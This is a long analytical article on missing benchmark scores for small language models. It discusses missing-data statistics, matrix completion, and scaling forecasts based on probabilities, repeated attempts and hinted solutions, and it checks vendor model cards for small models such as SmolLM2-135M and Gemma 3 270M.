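In these accuracy tests, the researchers hid published scores, predicted them and compared the predictions with the published values. Nobody can check a prediction this way for a cell that was empty from the start. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), which applies another method to the BenchPress table, has the same limit and notes that naturally missing entries are not ground truth.

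Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are overrepresented in their data, while the usual mathematical guarantees for filling in a table assume that every cell is equally likely to have a score. They kept this imbalance because the public record is uneven by nature and stricter rules would have left too little data.

The straight-line example shows that testing a method on hidden published scores can understate its error on unpublished ones. With a cut-off of 38%, the published scores for 1-billion-parameter models averaged 43.7% instead of 30%. A method that learns from the table will therefore predict about 43.7% for a model of that size. If a researcher tests the method by hiding some of the published scores, the median error will be only 3.3 points. On the unpublished scores, the median error will be 16 points, and every prediction will be too high.

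If the weak models' other published scores were also low, BenchPress would lower its predictions for those models and so do better than this. How much this helps depends on why the scores are missing.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. In the first, called missing completely at random, every score has the same chance of being missing, whatever the model or the result. This could happen if a temporary server fault wiped out a few test runs. Such gaps make estimates less precise but don't bias them.

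Technical failures are sometimes concentrated in a few models. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive AI writing, lacks only 1.15% of its outputs, but all 232 missing outputs belong to three of its 18 models. GPT-5.6 Luna is missing 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs. When the researchers rescored the models using only the scenarios all 18 had completed, the top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same, but seven models in the middle moved.

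Statisticians confusingly call scores "missing at random" if the chance that a score is missing depends only on data the researcher has. Suppose a developer publishes MMLU scores for all its models but runs GPQA Diamond only on those that score at least 40% on MMLU. The missing GPQA scores belong to weak models, but the MMLU scores explain why they are missing. If some models just above the cutoff perform like those just below it, a statistical model that includes both tests can estimate the missing scores reasonably well. It still has to extend the relation between the two tests to MMLU scores below 40%, so the estimates depend on the shape of the fitted curve.

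Scores are missing not at random, as in the eight-model example, if the score itself affects whether it is published, even among models that look alike in the rest of the data. This happens if the developer runs GPQA Diamond on every model and leaves out the low results. Among models with the same MMLU score, the published GPQA scores will then be unusually high, and a method that learns from them will overestimate the missing ones.

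Li's explanation, that the missing small models would score near random, is consistent with both of the last two cases. If a developer skips a hard test because the model is tiny, the researcher can account for that by including model size in the analysis. But a developer who withholds a poor result is acting on a score the researcher doesn't have. Researchers can't tell from the published table which happened, because they would need the missing scores to do so.

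A common remedy gives more weight to the kinds of scores that are rarely published, so that they stand in for similar ones that are missing. *Causal Matrix Completion* (2021) compares versions of this approach that estimate the chance that a score is present, either from known characteristics or from the pattern of gaps alone. Weighting works when those characteristics explain the gaps, but not when a score's absence depends on its value.

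*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) used simulated data in which missingness depended strongly on unexplained variation in the result. Where most values were missing, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 43% of the time, even though the weights used the exact probabilities. A version of Heckman's correction raised this to 89%, but only with a variable that affected whether a value was present and not the value itself. Without such a variable, the corrected intervals contained the true value 40% of the time.

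Howe then applied Heckman's correction to real benchmark results from Papers with Code, a public collection of results from machine-learning papers, but no suitable variable was available. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation between being published and scoring unusually well was exactly 1 or −1, a sign that the method had failed. Some of the other estimates had opposite signs, such as 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition tests and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe suggests page limits at conferences and the release dates of datasets as variables that might work.

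### A simulation that removes wrong answers

Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. They simulated all three kinds of missing data for models answering individual questions, using a formula much like that of Ho and colleagues. Because they generated the data, they knew each model's true ability.

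To test data missing not at random, they randomly chose some questions and deleted every wrong answer to them. Their new method still ranked the models accurately and recovered the underlying scores well. A standard statistical package, mirt, produced no estimates, even when fewer answers were missing. One likely reason is that a question with only right answers left has no variation to work with.

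The simulated gaps are milder than those in vendors' tables. Every weak model in the simulation still had a complete record on the unaffected questions, including its wrong answers. If the deletion affected half of 1,000 questions, about 500 would remain for measuring how weak each model was. A small model with no published scores on several benchmarks provides much less data for estimating the missing scores, and one with no published scores at all provides none.

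### Predicting models unlike the others

Zhang and colleagues tested how well predictions carry over to different models. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark. Each method used complete results for some models, plus up to 50 answers from each of the others, to estimate the others' full scores.

In one experiment, the researchers divided the models at random, so the two groups were similar. In another, the methods learned from the weaker half of the models and had to predict the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods:

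| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 randomly chosen answers | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 randomly chosen answers | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Filling in the table with a few factors | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| S-curve for each question | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Predicted answers, corrected for their average error | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The statistical methods clearly beat the plain average with similar models, but most did worse than it with stronger ones. There, regression had nearly three times the error of the plain average, and the method most like BenchPress did even worse. The S-curve method, which is related to the formula behind the ECI, was much more accurate than those two but still less accurate than the average.

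Only the method in the last row stayed ahead. It predicts the model's answer to every question, checks the predictions against the 50 real answers and adjusts for the average error. Its advantage was modest and, like the other methods, it was less accurate for models that were less similar to the rest.

Estimating scores for the missing small models would mean predicting in the opposite direction, from stronger models to weaker ones, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. But for almost all methods that learn from other models, errors tended to be larger when the new model's right and wrong answers were less like those of the other models. A model that guesses most answers is unlikely to have a pattern similar to that of a large model that gets them right.

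Newer methods can use more of the available evidence. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) introduces one that compares the content of models' stored answers, even when the models answered different questions. But it still needs answers from the model whose score is being predicted. Collecting even a few from a small open-weight model would mean running it, and running the whole test often takes little more work. Prediction saves the most for big models and expensive tests, where small model size is least likely to be keeping scores near chance.

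## The case for changing the test so that small models score above chance

Running a hard test on a small model may only replace a blank cell with a zero. Delphi is a family of open-weight models built for studying scaling, with training compute from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark. Models at the ten lowest levels of compute all scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the largest scored 25.9%. The table has no gaps, but the ten low scores are almost useless for predicting the largest model's score.

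Researchers concerned about this problem want to change how they test models. IKP adds easy questions. Other researchers keep the hard questions and look at the probability a model gives to the right answer, let the model try each question thousands of times, or show it part of the solution.

### Probability in place of right or wrong

The use of probabilities grew out of a dispute over "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models.

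In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose that an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵:

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
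|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 7.8% |
| 80% | 32.8% |
| 95% | 77.4% |

A model whose accuracy improves from 20% to 40% per digit has learned a lot, but on a test of 200 questions it would go from about zero right answers to two.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested four OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With enough additional test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance when only exactly correct answers counted. When they scored the same outputs by how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved steadily with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

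The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question, so a lower score is better. Sudden jumps by Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice questions disappeared under this score.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, object that a score such as the Brier score can improve when the model has learned nothing useful. A model that always puts 100% on option A and one that always puts 25% on each of four options would both be right about a quarter of the time, and neither uses the question, but their Brier scores are 1.5 and 0.75. A small model that only became less overconfident would therefore appear to improve.

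A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation, show jumps even after the metric changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

A scaling fit can be made without settling the dispute, but it requires a smooth measure that a forecaster can convert back into accuracy, and that conversion has turned out to be difficult. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns 40% probability to the correct one of four options. The model answers correctly if the other three options get 20% each, but wrongly if one of them gets the whole 60%, even though the probability of the correct option is the same.

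"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" measured how the scoring method affects the relation between benchmark performance and training compute, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 100% reduced that share to about 40%. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the relation further. Much of the weakening therefore comes from the probabilities that models assign to the wrong options, and averaging over many questions does not cancel out this effect.

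Probabilities work better for decisions that don't require a forecast of accuracy. The finer measure that the *Olmo 3* team uses for its small experiments is one example. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compare training datasets by checking how often the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an expert's solution are among a small model's five most likely guesses, with weights that depend on how frequent the tokens are. To choose datasets as reliably from accuracy alone, a developer would need roughly 10,000 times as much compute. They attribute this to a model being able to follow an expert's reasoning before it can produce its own.

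To forecast accuracy, researchers usually fit two curves, one from compute to a probability measure and one from that measure to accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues argue that the errors of the two curves compound. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried the method on the Delphi models, using the probability the models gave to GSM8K's worked solutions. The forecasts stayed near zero and missed the largest model's accuracy by 16 to 24 points. The probabilities did change with compute, but the accuracies used to fit the second curve were all near zero. Adding eleven stronger models from other developers fixed the second curve, but the largest Delphi model is near that curve's steepest part, so small errors in the first curve had a large effect on the forecast. A developer training the strongest model yet would have no stronger models to add.

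### Thousands of attempts at each question

A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of failing all of 200 attempts. If it succeeds once, its measured score will be 0.5%, five times too high. In 10,000 attempts it will succeed about ten times, and the probability of no success is less than one in 20,000. The standard error is then about 0.03 percentage points, small enough to distinguish this model from one with a success rate of 0.3%.

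*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method based on this idea, called PassUntil. The model keeps answering a question until it has been right r times, where r is 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Easy questions finish quickly, so most of the computing goes to the hard ones, with a limit of 100,000 attempts.

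If sampling stops at the r-th success, after K attempts, the estimate r/K is too high on average. For a true rate of 0.1%, the estimate averages about 0.69% when sampling stops at the first success and about 0.2% when it stops at the second. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias, but it requires at least two successes.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and fitted their success rates with the formula the Apple team later used, but with model size instead of compute. PassUntil measures low scores precisely enough that the fit can include the near-chance runs the Apple team drops.

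Hu and colleagues used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that the 2.4-billion-parameter model would score 5.987% on HumanEval, the Python programming test. It scored 5.990%. A match that close must be partly luck. For a second series of models, the prediction was 4.40% and the result 4.28%, and on a task of guessing films from emojis, they were 0.31% and 0.26%. The target model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest model in the fit.

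The method worked less well on eight tasks in which models had to pick up unusual patterns from examples. On three of them, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, improvement accelerated as models grew, so extending the trend from small models would have underestimated the performance of larger ones.

PassUntil doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where someone guessing among four options needs only about four attempts to get a question right. Open-answer tests can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave several weak models 4,096 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. Gemma 3 270M, one of the small models Li found missing from vendors' tables, scored 0.103%, and the 13-billion-parameter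 Llama 2 scored 0.059%. These scores are precise, since each model made almost 250,000 attempts, but they are no evidence that either model can solve the problems. Giving AIME's chance level as "about 0%" is accurate enough for an ordinary table but not for this kind of test. Hu and colleagues removed film titles that were common words because a model could produce them by chance.

Later work has mostly used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, gave the Pythia models up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 GSM8K problems. With one attempt, the fitted curve levelled off at a success rate of about 14% as training compute increased. By about 100 attempts that ceiling was gone, and success rates rose faster with compute.

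Forecasting the largest model reliably required a model with at least about a hundredth of its compute for one or 100 attempts, and about a thirtieth for 10,000 attempts. Fits based on the probability of a reference solution had much more stable constants than the other fits, but their forecasts were about as accurate. Krajewski and colleagues forecast pass@k on HumanEval with an average error of 2.8 points.

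A forecast of pass@k also predicts a different quantity from the one in a benchmark table, which usually reports a single attempt. Someone guessing AIME answers at random would solve 63% of the problems at least once in 1,000 attempts at each.

### Showing the model part of the solution

Van Adrichem and colleagues make each problem easier by an adjustable amount, the hint level H. At H = 0 the test is the original benchmark. They raise H in three ways:

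- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. At H = 0.4 the model sees the first 40%.
- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides randomly chosen words. At H = 0.4 the model sees 40% of the words.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger "teacher" model influence every token. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the model being tested and samples the next token from the result.

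GSM8K comes with worked solutions. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions, the researchers collected solutions from Claude and GPT models, kept the correct ones, and had a Claude model rewrite them to stop before the answer. An automated search followed by inspection found that 4 of the 600 AIME solutions and 2 of the 1,760 HLE solutions still revealed the answer.

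Hints raise small models' scores above chance. With half the words of the solution masked, every Delphi model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7% on GSM8K. Accuracy rose smoothly with H, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones.

The researchers then fit one formula to all the models in a family at all hint levels:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

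C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute or of model size, and σ is the S-shaped function used earlier. β₁ is the effect of a tenfold increase in scale, β₂ is the effect of one unit of hint, and β₃ shifts the whole curve sideways. A is the ceiling of the S-curve and L is its lower limit. Accuracy stays at the floor F until the S-curve rises above it. To forecast a large model's accuracy on the original test, they enter its scale and set the hint, H, to 0.

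A constructed example shows how hinted scores can replace the missing trend. Let F and L be 0, A be 100%, β₁ be 2, β₂ be 8 and β₃ be −47. The formula then gives:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | No hint | H = 0.75 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | 4.7% | 26.9% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.09% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 10²³ | 26.9% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

Without hints, both small models would score zero on almost any test. With hints, comparing the two rows shows the effect of a tenfold increase in compute, and comparing the two columns shows the effect of the hint. Here a full unit of hint has the same effect as four tenfold increases in compute, so the largest model without a hint should match the smallest model with a full hint, at 26.9%.

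The calculation assumes that the first three quarters of the hint are worth as much per unit as the last quarter. This can't be tested on the small models because they score near zero until the hint is large. If the full hint were worth 7 instead of 8, the largest model's true score would be 50%. The truncation results give a reason to doubt the assumption, since accuracy on the real benchmarks barely moved until the model had seen most of the solution. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that experiments on small models alone can never establish that a pattern continues at larger scale.

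A hint also has to help capable models more than incapable ones. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues gave the model the right answer with probability H. Every model that scores zero without a hint then gets the same score with one, and they prove that such a hint can't improve the best possible forecast. Partial solutions can improve it, because one model may be able to finish a calculation that another can't.

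### The Delphi forecasts

With logit mixing, a prediction fitted to Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs came within 3 points of the largest model's 25.9% accuracy on GSM8K. That model was trained with 10²³ FLOPs. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same small models' unhinted scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points.

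When fitted to only the three smallest levels of compute, the ordinary curve errs in the other direction and overshoots the larger models' scores. Both errors occur because tiny differences between near-zero scores determine the slope. For example, suppose a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOPs scores 0.5% and one trained with 10²⁰ scores 1%. An S-curve from 0% to 100% through these points predicts a score of 8% at 10²³. If the second model had scored 2%, the prediction would be 58%.

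The hinted forecast was less fragile but still needed careful measurement. Over nine fits using three to eleven levels of compute, logit mixing gave an average error of 3.3 points and a largest error of 6.6. Those fits averaged three separately trained copies of the model at each level. With only the copies in the original Delphi release, usually one per level, the average error rose to 10.2 points. Getting the smaller error means paying for extra training runs, though at these sizes they are cheap compared with the large run.

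The teacher was Llama 3.1 8B with the full solution in its prompt. Truncation and masking don't need a teacher, but they help weak models less. Delphi models below 10²² FLOPs scored at most 12% under truncation, even when they saw the whole solution up to the answer. In extrapolations of more than a factor of ten in compute, forecasts from masking were much too low and those from truncation were much too high. Averaging the two worked well, but this depends on the errors continuing to fall on opposite sides of the true value.

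### Other model families and the excluded results

The researchers also tested released models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families, using parameter count as the scale. Across all the families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. The average of truncation and masking predicted the largest model's score more accurately than the ordinary curve in 17 of the 19 comparisons in the main results. In the most extreme case, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on AIME. It scored about 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

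The main results cover only five pairs of model family and benchmark: Delphi on GSM8K, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 on AIME, and Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on HLE. Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded a pair if every model scored zero without hints, or if every model scored above zero. Taken literally, the second rule would exclude Delphi, whose weakest models score at least 0.5%, so "zero" presumably includes near-zero scores. An appendix covers three more pairs: Qwen3 on AIME, and Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 on HLE. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not run Qwen3.5 on AIME.

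The exclusions make sense for a study of forecasting from scores at the floor. Qwen3's smallest model already scores 13% on AIME, so a forecaster can fit an ordinary curve to that family's scores. But the exclusion rule uses the scores of the largest models, which a real forecaster doesn't have yet. It also leaves out families that stay near zero at every size, which removes the cases in which a method could wrongly predict a rise. On HLE, the Qwen2.5 models score between 2.1% and 3.2% with no clear gain from size, and a useful method would have to predict that flat result too.

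Van Adrichem and colleagues also compared hints with pass@k by treating each doubling of attempts as one more level of hint. The pass@k forecasts were generally better than those from the ordinary curve but worse than those from truncation and masking.

### Whether the easier test measures the same ability

Finishing someone else's solution is a different task from finding one, and a model could be better at the first than its size or unaided score would suggest. The clearest warning came from logit mixing with the Qwen2.5 models on AIME, where the smaller models outscored the larger ones at intermediate hint levels. The small models' next-token predictions were less confident, so the teacher's logits overrode them more often. When the two disagreed about the most likely token at H = 1, the teacher's choice ranked first after mixing 51% of the time with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and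 37% of the time with the 7-billion one, so the larger model was in effect getting a weaker hint. Rescaling the teacher's logits mostly fixed the order, but the researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

They also checked whether hints preserve the order of very weak models from different families. They chose seven models scoring between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME and seven scoring between 1.7% and 3.0% on HLE, and used at least 1,024 attempts per problem to establish the true order. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for an unrelated one. With truncation, one hinted attempt per problem recovered the order about as well as five ordinary attempts on AIME and six on HLE. With masking, a hinted attempt was no better than an ordinary one on AIME, because some families gained more from the hints than others.

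Ranking the same models by the probability they gave to reference solutions did worse, with a τ of 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on HLE. Pass@k didn't always agree with single-attempt accuracy either. On HLE, the agreement fell from 0.62 with five attempts to 0.05 with 50. When models score near the floor, their ranking can depend on which reasonable measure a researcher picks.

Van Adrichem and colleagues fit a separate formula to each model family, so β₂, the value of a hint, can differ between families. Hinted scores are harder to use in a table of models from many developers. A single fit to a collection like Li's 93 models would have to assume that a hint helps all of them equally, or estimate its value separately for developers with only one or two models.

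### Who can run such a test

Truncation and masking change only the prompt, so they can work with closed models. Logit mixing needs the tested model's logits and, in this version, a teacher with the same tokenizer. Most of the released families have their own tokenizer, so the teacher had to come from the same family. Probability measures need token probabilities, which closed models often don't provide. The method of Patel and colleagues needs only the text of an expert's solution, so a closed model can write that solution, but it still needs probabilities from the model being tested. Repeated attempts work with any model that people can query, but they cost too much for long tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues put a single attempt at one cybersecurity evaluation at $3,000 to $5,000 for a frontier model.

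Hints also require a correct worked solution to every problem. The researchers used only 176 of the 2,500 questions in HLE. They removed questions with images, multiple-choice questions, questions that suggested possible answers, and questions for which they could not generate a correct solution. The last exclusion leaves only questions that a frontier model can already solve. On the hardest benchmarks, where even large models score near zero, few such questions may remain.

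## Whether small models are missing because they score near chance

Li says that SmolLM2-135M, Gemma 3 270M and many older mid-sized models are missing from benchmark tables because they score near chance, but did not test this. Checking whether the missing models would score near chance is fairly easy, but showing that this is why their scores are missing is much harder, because a model can score near chance and be missing for an unrelated reason.

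By Li's own numbers, tiny models can account for only a small share of the absences. Only six of the 93 open-weight models have fewer than a billion parameters, so at least 57 of the 63 models missing from the GPQA Diamond comparison and at least 77 of the 83 missing from the SimpleQA one are larger. Some of those larger models would also score low, since both tests are hard.

### Rival explanations

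Several things could leave the same blank cell in a table, and they predict different patterns elsewhere:

| Reason for the blank | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| The developer ran the test and withheld a poor score | Developers rarely publish near-chance scores, and the ones they do publish tend to be lucky |
| The developer expected a poor score and never ran the test | Reruns give near-chance scores, but the developer still publishes bad results on tests it did run |
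| The model came out before the benchmark | Large models of the same age lack the score as well |
| The developer chose tests that suit small models | Small models have their own list of tests, which also omits some they could do reasonably well on |
| The test cost too much | Blanks are most common for large models and long tests |
| Outside evaluators tested the leading models first | Small models are missing from independent tables even where their developers have published scores |

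For a scaling fit, it matters most whether a developer withheld a score or never ran the test, because only a developer who has seen a score can decide whether to publish it based on its value.

### What the developers of the two models report

The table compares scores for SmolLM2-135M and Gemma 3 270M, both without instruction training, as listed on Hugging Face's *SmolLM2* model card and Google's *gemma 3 270m* card. The companies did not always use the same number of worked examples, so small differences between the columns mean little.

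| Test | Chance level | SmolLM2-135M | Gemma 3 270M |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50% | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 42.1% | 40.9% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| TriviaQA | about 0% | 4.1% | 15.4% |
| MMLU, cloze format | 25% | 31.5% | not listed |
| GSM8K | about 0% | 1.4% | not listed |
| GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, SimpleQA | 25%, about 10%, about 0% | not listed | not listed |

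Li is right that all three benchmarks are missing for both models. But both companies published near-chance scores for these models on other tests. On WinoGrande, neither model is clearly better than a coin toss, since the set developers usually report has 1,267 questions, which gives a standard error of 1.4 points. Google also lists 61.4% for Gemma 3 270M on BoolQ, roughly the score from answering "yes" every time. The instruction-trained version got 26.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, where guessing scores about 25%. If either company had a policy of hiding near-chance scores, these would be missing too.

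Hugging Face chose the cloze format for MMLU, on which small models score better than when they have to pick a letter. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the whole family, treats it as notable that the 1.7-billion-parameter model beat chance (25%) on the lettered version after training on eight trillion tokens. The 135-million-parameter model was trained on only two trillion, and its lettered score would probably have been close to chance. Using the cloze format kept that score off the card without leaving an obvious gap.

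Release dates explain little about the missing scores for these two models. Universal Computing Research's *Small language model evaluation*, a leaderboard for small models, dates SmolLM2-135M to 31 October 2024. SimpleQA appeared at almost the same time, so its absence from the card is unsurprising, but Hugging Face had been running GPQA and MMLU-Pro on its own public leaderboard since June 2024. All three benchmarks existed by the time Google released Gemma 3 270M, on 14 August 2025 according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 3 270M*.

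Release dates matter much more for the older mid-sized models in Li's claim. MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA came out in 2024, so the original report for any model released before that year has no score on either, however good the model was. Blaming low scores for those gaps would require evidence that the developers later tested their old models, which they rarely have a reason to do.

The compute needed for evaluation is an even weaker explanation for why the two small models are missing. SmolLM2-135M fits in less than a gigabyte of memory, and GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions.

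Developers' choice of tests that suit small models explains their absence better than near-chance scores do. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* describes the model as "designed from the ground up for task-specific fine-tuning" and highlights its result on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Someone who wants a tiny model to sort customer messages has little use for its score on graduate-level physics. Google's list of results for the model also leaves out every mathematics and programming test, although the instruction-trained Gemma 3 1B scored 62.8% on GSM8K and 41.5% on HumanEval.

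The SmolLM2 paper offers some support for Li. Ben Allal and colleagues report MMLU-Pro scores of 19.4% for their 1.7-billion-parameter model, 11.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 13.7% for Qwen2.5 1.5B, two rivals of similar size. They refer readers to the model cards for the two smaller SmolLM2 models, and the 135M card doesn't include MMLU-Pro. So the team already had the test set up and was willing to publish a near-chance score for a competitor, but did not list a score for its own smallest model. The team may have run the test and left out a bad result, or expected a bad result and not run it, and the documents don't show which.

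### Outside scores for the missing cells

Outside scores exist for at least three of the six cells, and all three are low:

| Model | GPQA Diamond (chance 25%) | MMLU-Pro (chance about 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | – | 10.85% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 22.4% | 5.5% |

The SmolLM2 figure is from the model's Hugging Face page, which cites the MMLU-Pro leaderboard. The Gemma figures are from Design for Online's *Gemma 3 270M*, a page that compiles other people's results and cites Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently.

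The GPQA Diamond score is within one standard error of guessing, and 10.85% on MMLU-Pro is what guessing would produce, since some questions have fewer than ten options. Gemma's 5.5% on MMLU-Pro, over about 12,000 questions, is some 16 standard errors below chance, so the model can't have been guessing a letter each time. It probably often failed to give an answer that the grading program could read. "Near random" fairly describes how useful this score is, but a curve with its floor fixed at 10% would not fit it.

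No similar figures are available for SimpleQA, but the developers could easily have predicted the results without running the test. The version of Gemma 3 1B without instruction training got 39.8% on TriviaQA, a much easier test of facts, while the instruction-trained version got only 2.2% on SimpleQA. Gemma 3 270M and SmolLM2-135M did far worse on TriviaQA, so they would probably get almost nothing right on SimpleQA.

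So the checkable half of Li's claim holds up for these two models, at least on the cells with outside scores.

### Near-chance scores that developers did publish

The clearest evidence against a general habit of withholding comes from Google's other small models. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives these scores for instruction-trained models:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | SimpleQA |
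|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 19.2% | 14.7% | 2.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.7% | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.8% | 43.6% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.8% | 46.8% | 5.3% |

Google's report gives GPQA Diamond scores for seven Gemma models, even though four of those scores are within two standard errors of guessing. Gemma 3 1B answered 38 of the 198 questions correctly, and a model that only guessed would do that badly about one time in thirty. Its 14.7% on MMLU-Pro is too high to be luck on such a long test, but it is only about 5% after correction for guessing.

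For the versions without instruction training, Google's model card lists GPQA scores of 15.0% for the model with 4 billion parameters, 25.4% for the one with 12 billion and 24.3% for the one with 27 billion. The largest is well within the range of sizes that vendors usually report, yet its score is no better than guessing. The smallest model's score is at least three standard errors below chance, so again the model probably gave many answers that the grader couldn't read.

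The same table leaves out the 1-billion-parameter model, although the card includes it in the tables for reasoning and multilingual tests. This looks like the kind of omission Li has in mind. But in the multilingual table, Google reports that the model scored 24.9% on Global-MMLU-Lite, a four-option test where guessing would score about 25%. Google was evidently willing to publish a chance-level score for this model, so it may have left it out of the science and programming table for some other reason.

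*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, by Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), lists more examples from other companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B scores 22.9% on GPQA Diamond, and two of IBM's Granite 4.0 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, both score 25.2%. Kumar and colleagues took scores from developers' reports and model cards where they could and otherwise ran the tests themselves, so at least some of these scores are probably vendor-published. Small models don't always score near chance on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-0.6B scores 24.7%, well above both chance and the larger Gemma 3 1B.

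These scores allow a rough check for withholding. If several developers had models that could only guess on GPQA Diamond, and withheld the lowest scores after seeing them, the published scores would mostly be above the 25% expected from guessing. But the three smallest models named here, Qwen3-0.6B (22.9%), Gemma 3 1B (19.2%) and Gemma 2 2B (24.7%), all scored below 25%. Three scores are very few, and unreadable answers may have lowered them, but a developer who wanted to hide a bad result would probably not have published the 19.2%.

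A developer may publish different scores for a small model depending on whether it comes out together with larger ones. Google released Gemma 3 1B with three larger models and ran nearly the same tests on all four. A blank column would have drawn attention. Gemma 3 270M came out five months later, too late for the March 2025 technical report, and Google gave it a separate table with its own list of tests. SmolLM2-135M also has its own card. If this pattern is general, the choice of scores published for a tiny model depends partly on how its developer packages the release, which has nothing to do with the model's ability.

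### Twenty-five missing mathematics scores

Kumar and colleagues also had missing scores and filled them in, which is rare. They asked whether the way models play economic games, such as sharing a common resource, predicts how well teams of the same models write scientific reports. To separate cooperation from general ability, they needed every model's score on a few standard benchmarks, including MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems from the larger MATH benchmark.

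They had 41 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They found no published MATH-500 score for 25 of them, so they tested those 25 themselves. The models could reason step by step but had no tools, and the grading program was designed to accept answers in different formats.

Near-chance scores do not explain why developers omitted these 25 models. Guessing would score close to zero, and the lowest score among all 41 models was 36.6%, for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 8B. Only five models scored below 50%, so at least 20 of the 25 missing models got at least half of the problems right. Even Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study, scored 55.2%.

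Some of these gaps probably come from small differences between versions of a test. Google had published MATH scores of 48.0%, 75.6%, 83.8% and 89.0% for the four Gemma 3 models, but apparently none for MATH-500, a 500-problem subset. Kumar and colleagues list MATH-500 scores of 43.4%, 70.4%, 79.2% and 83.8%, each about five points lower. In a table with a MATH-500 column, all four models would look unreported, although Google had tested them on essentially the same problems.

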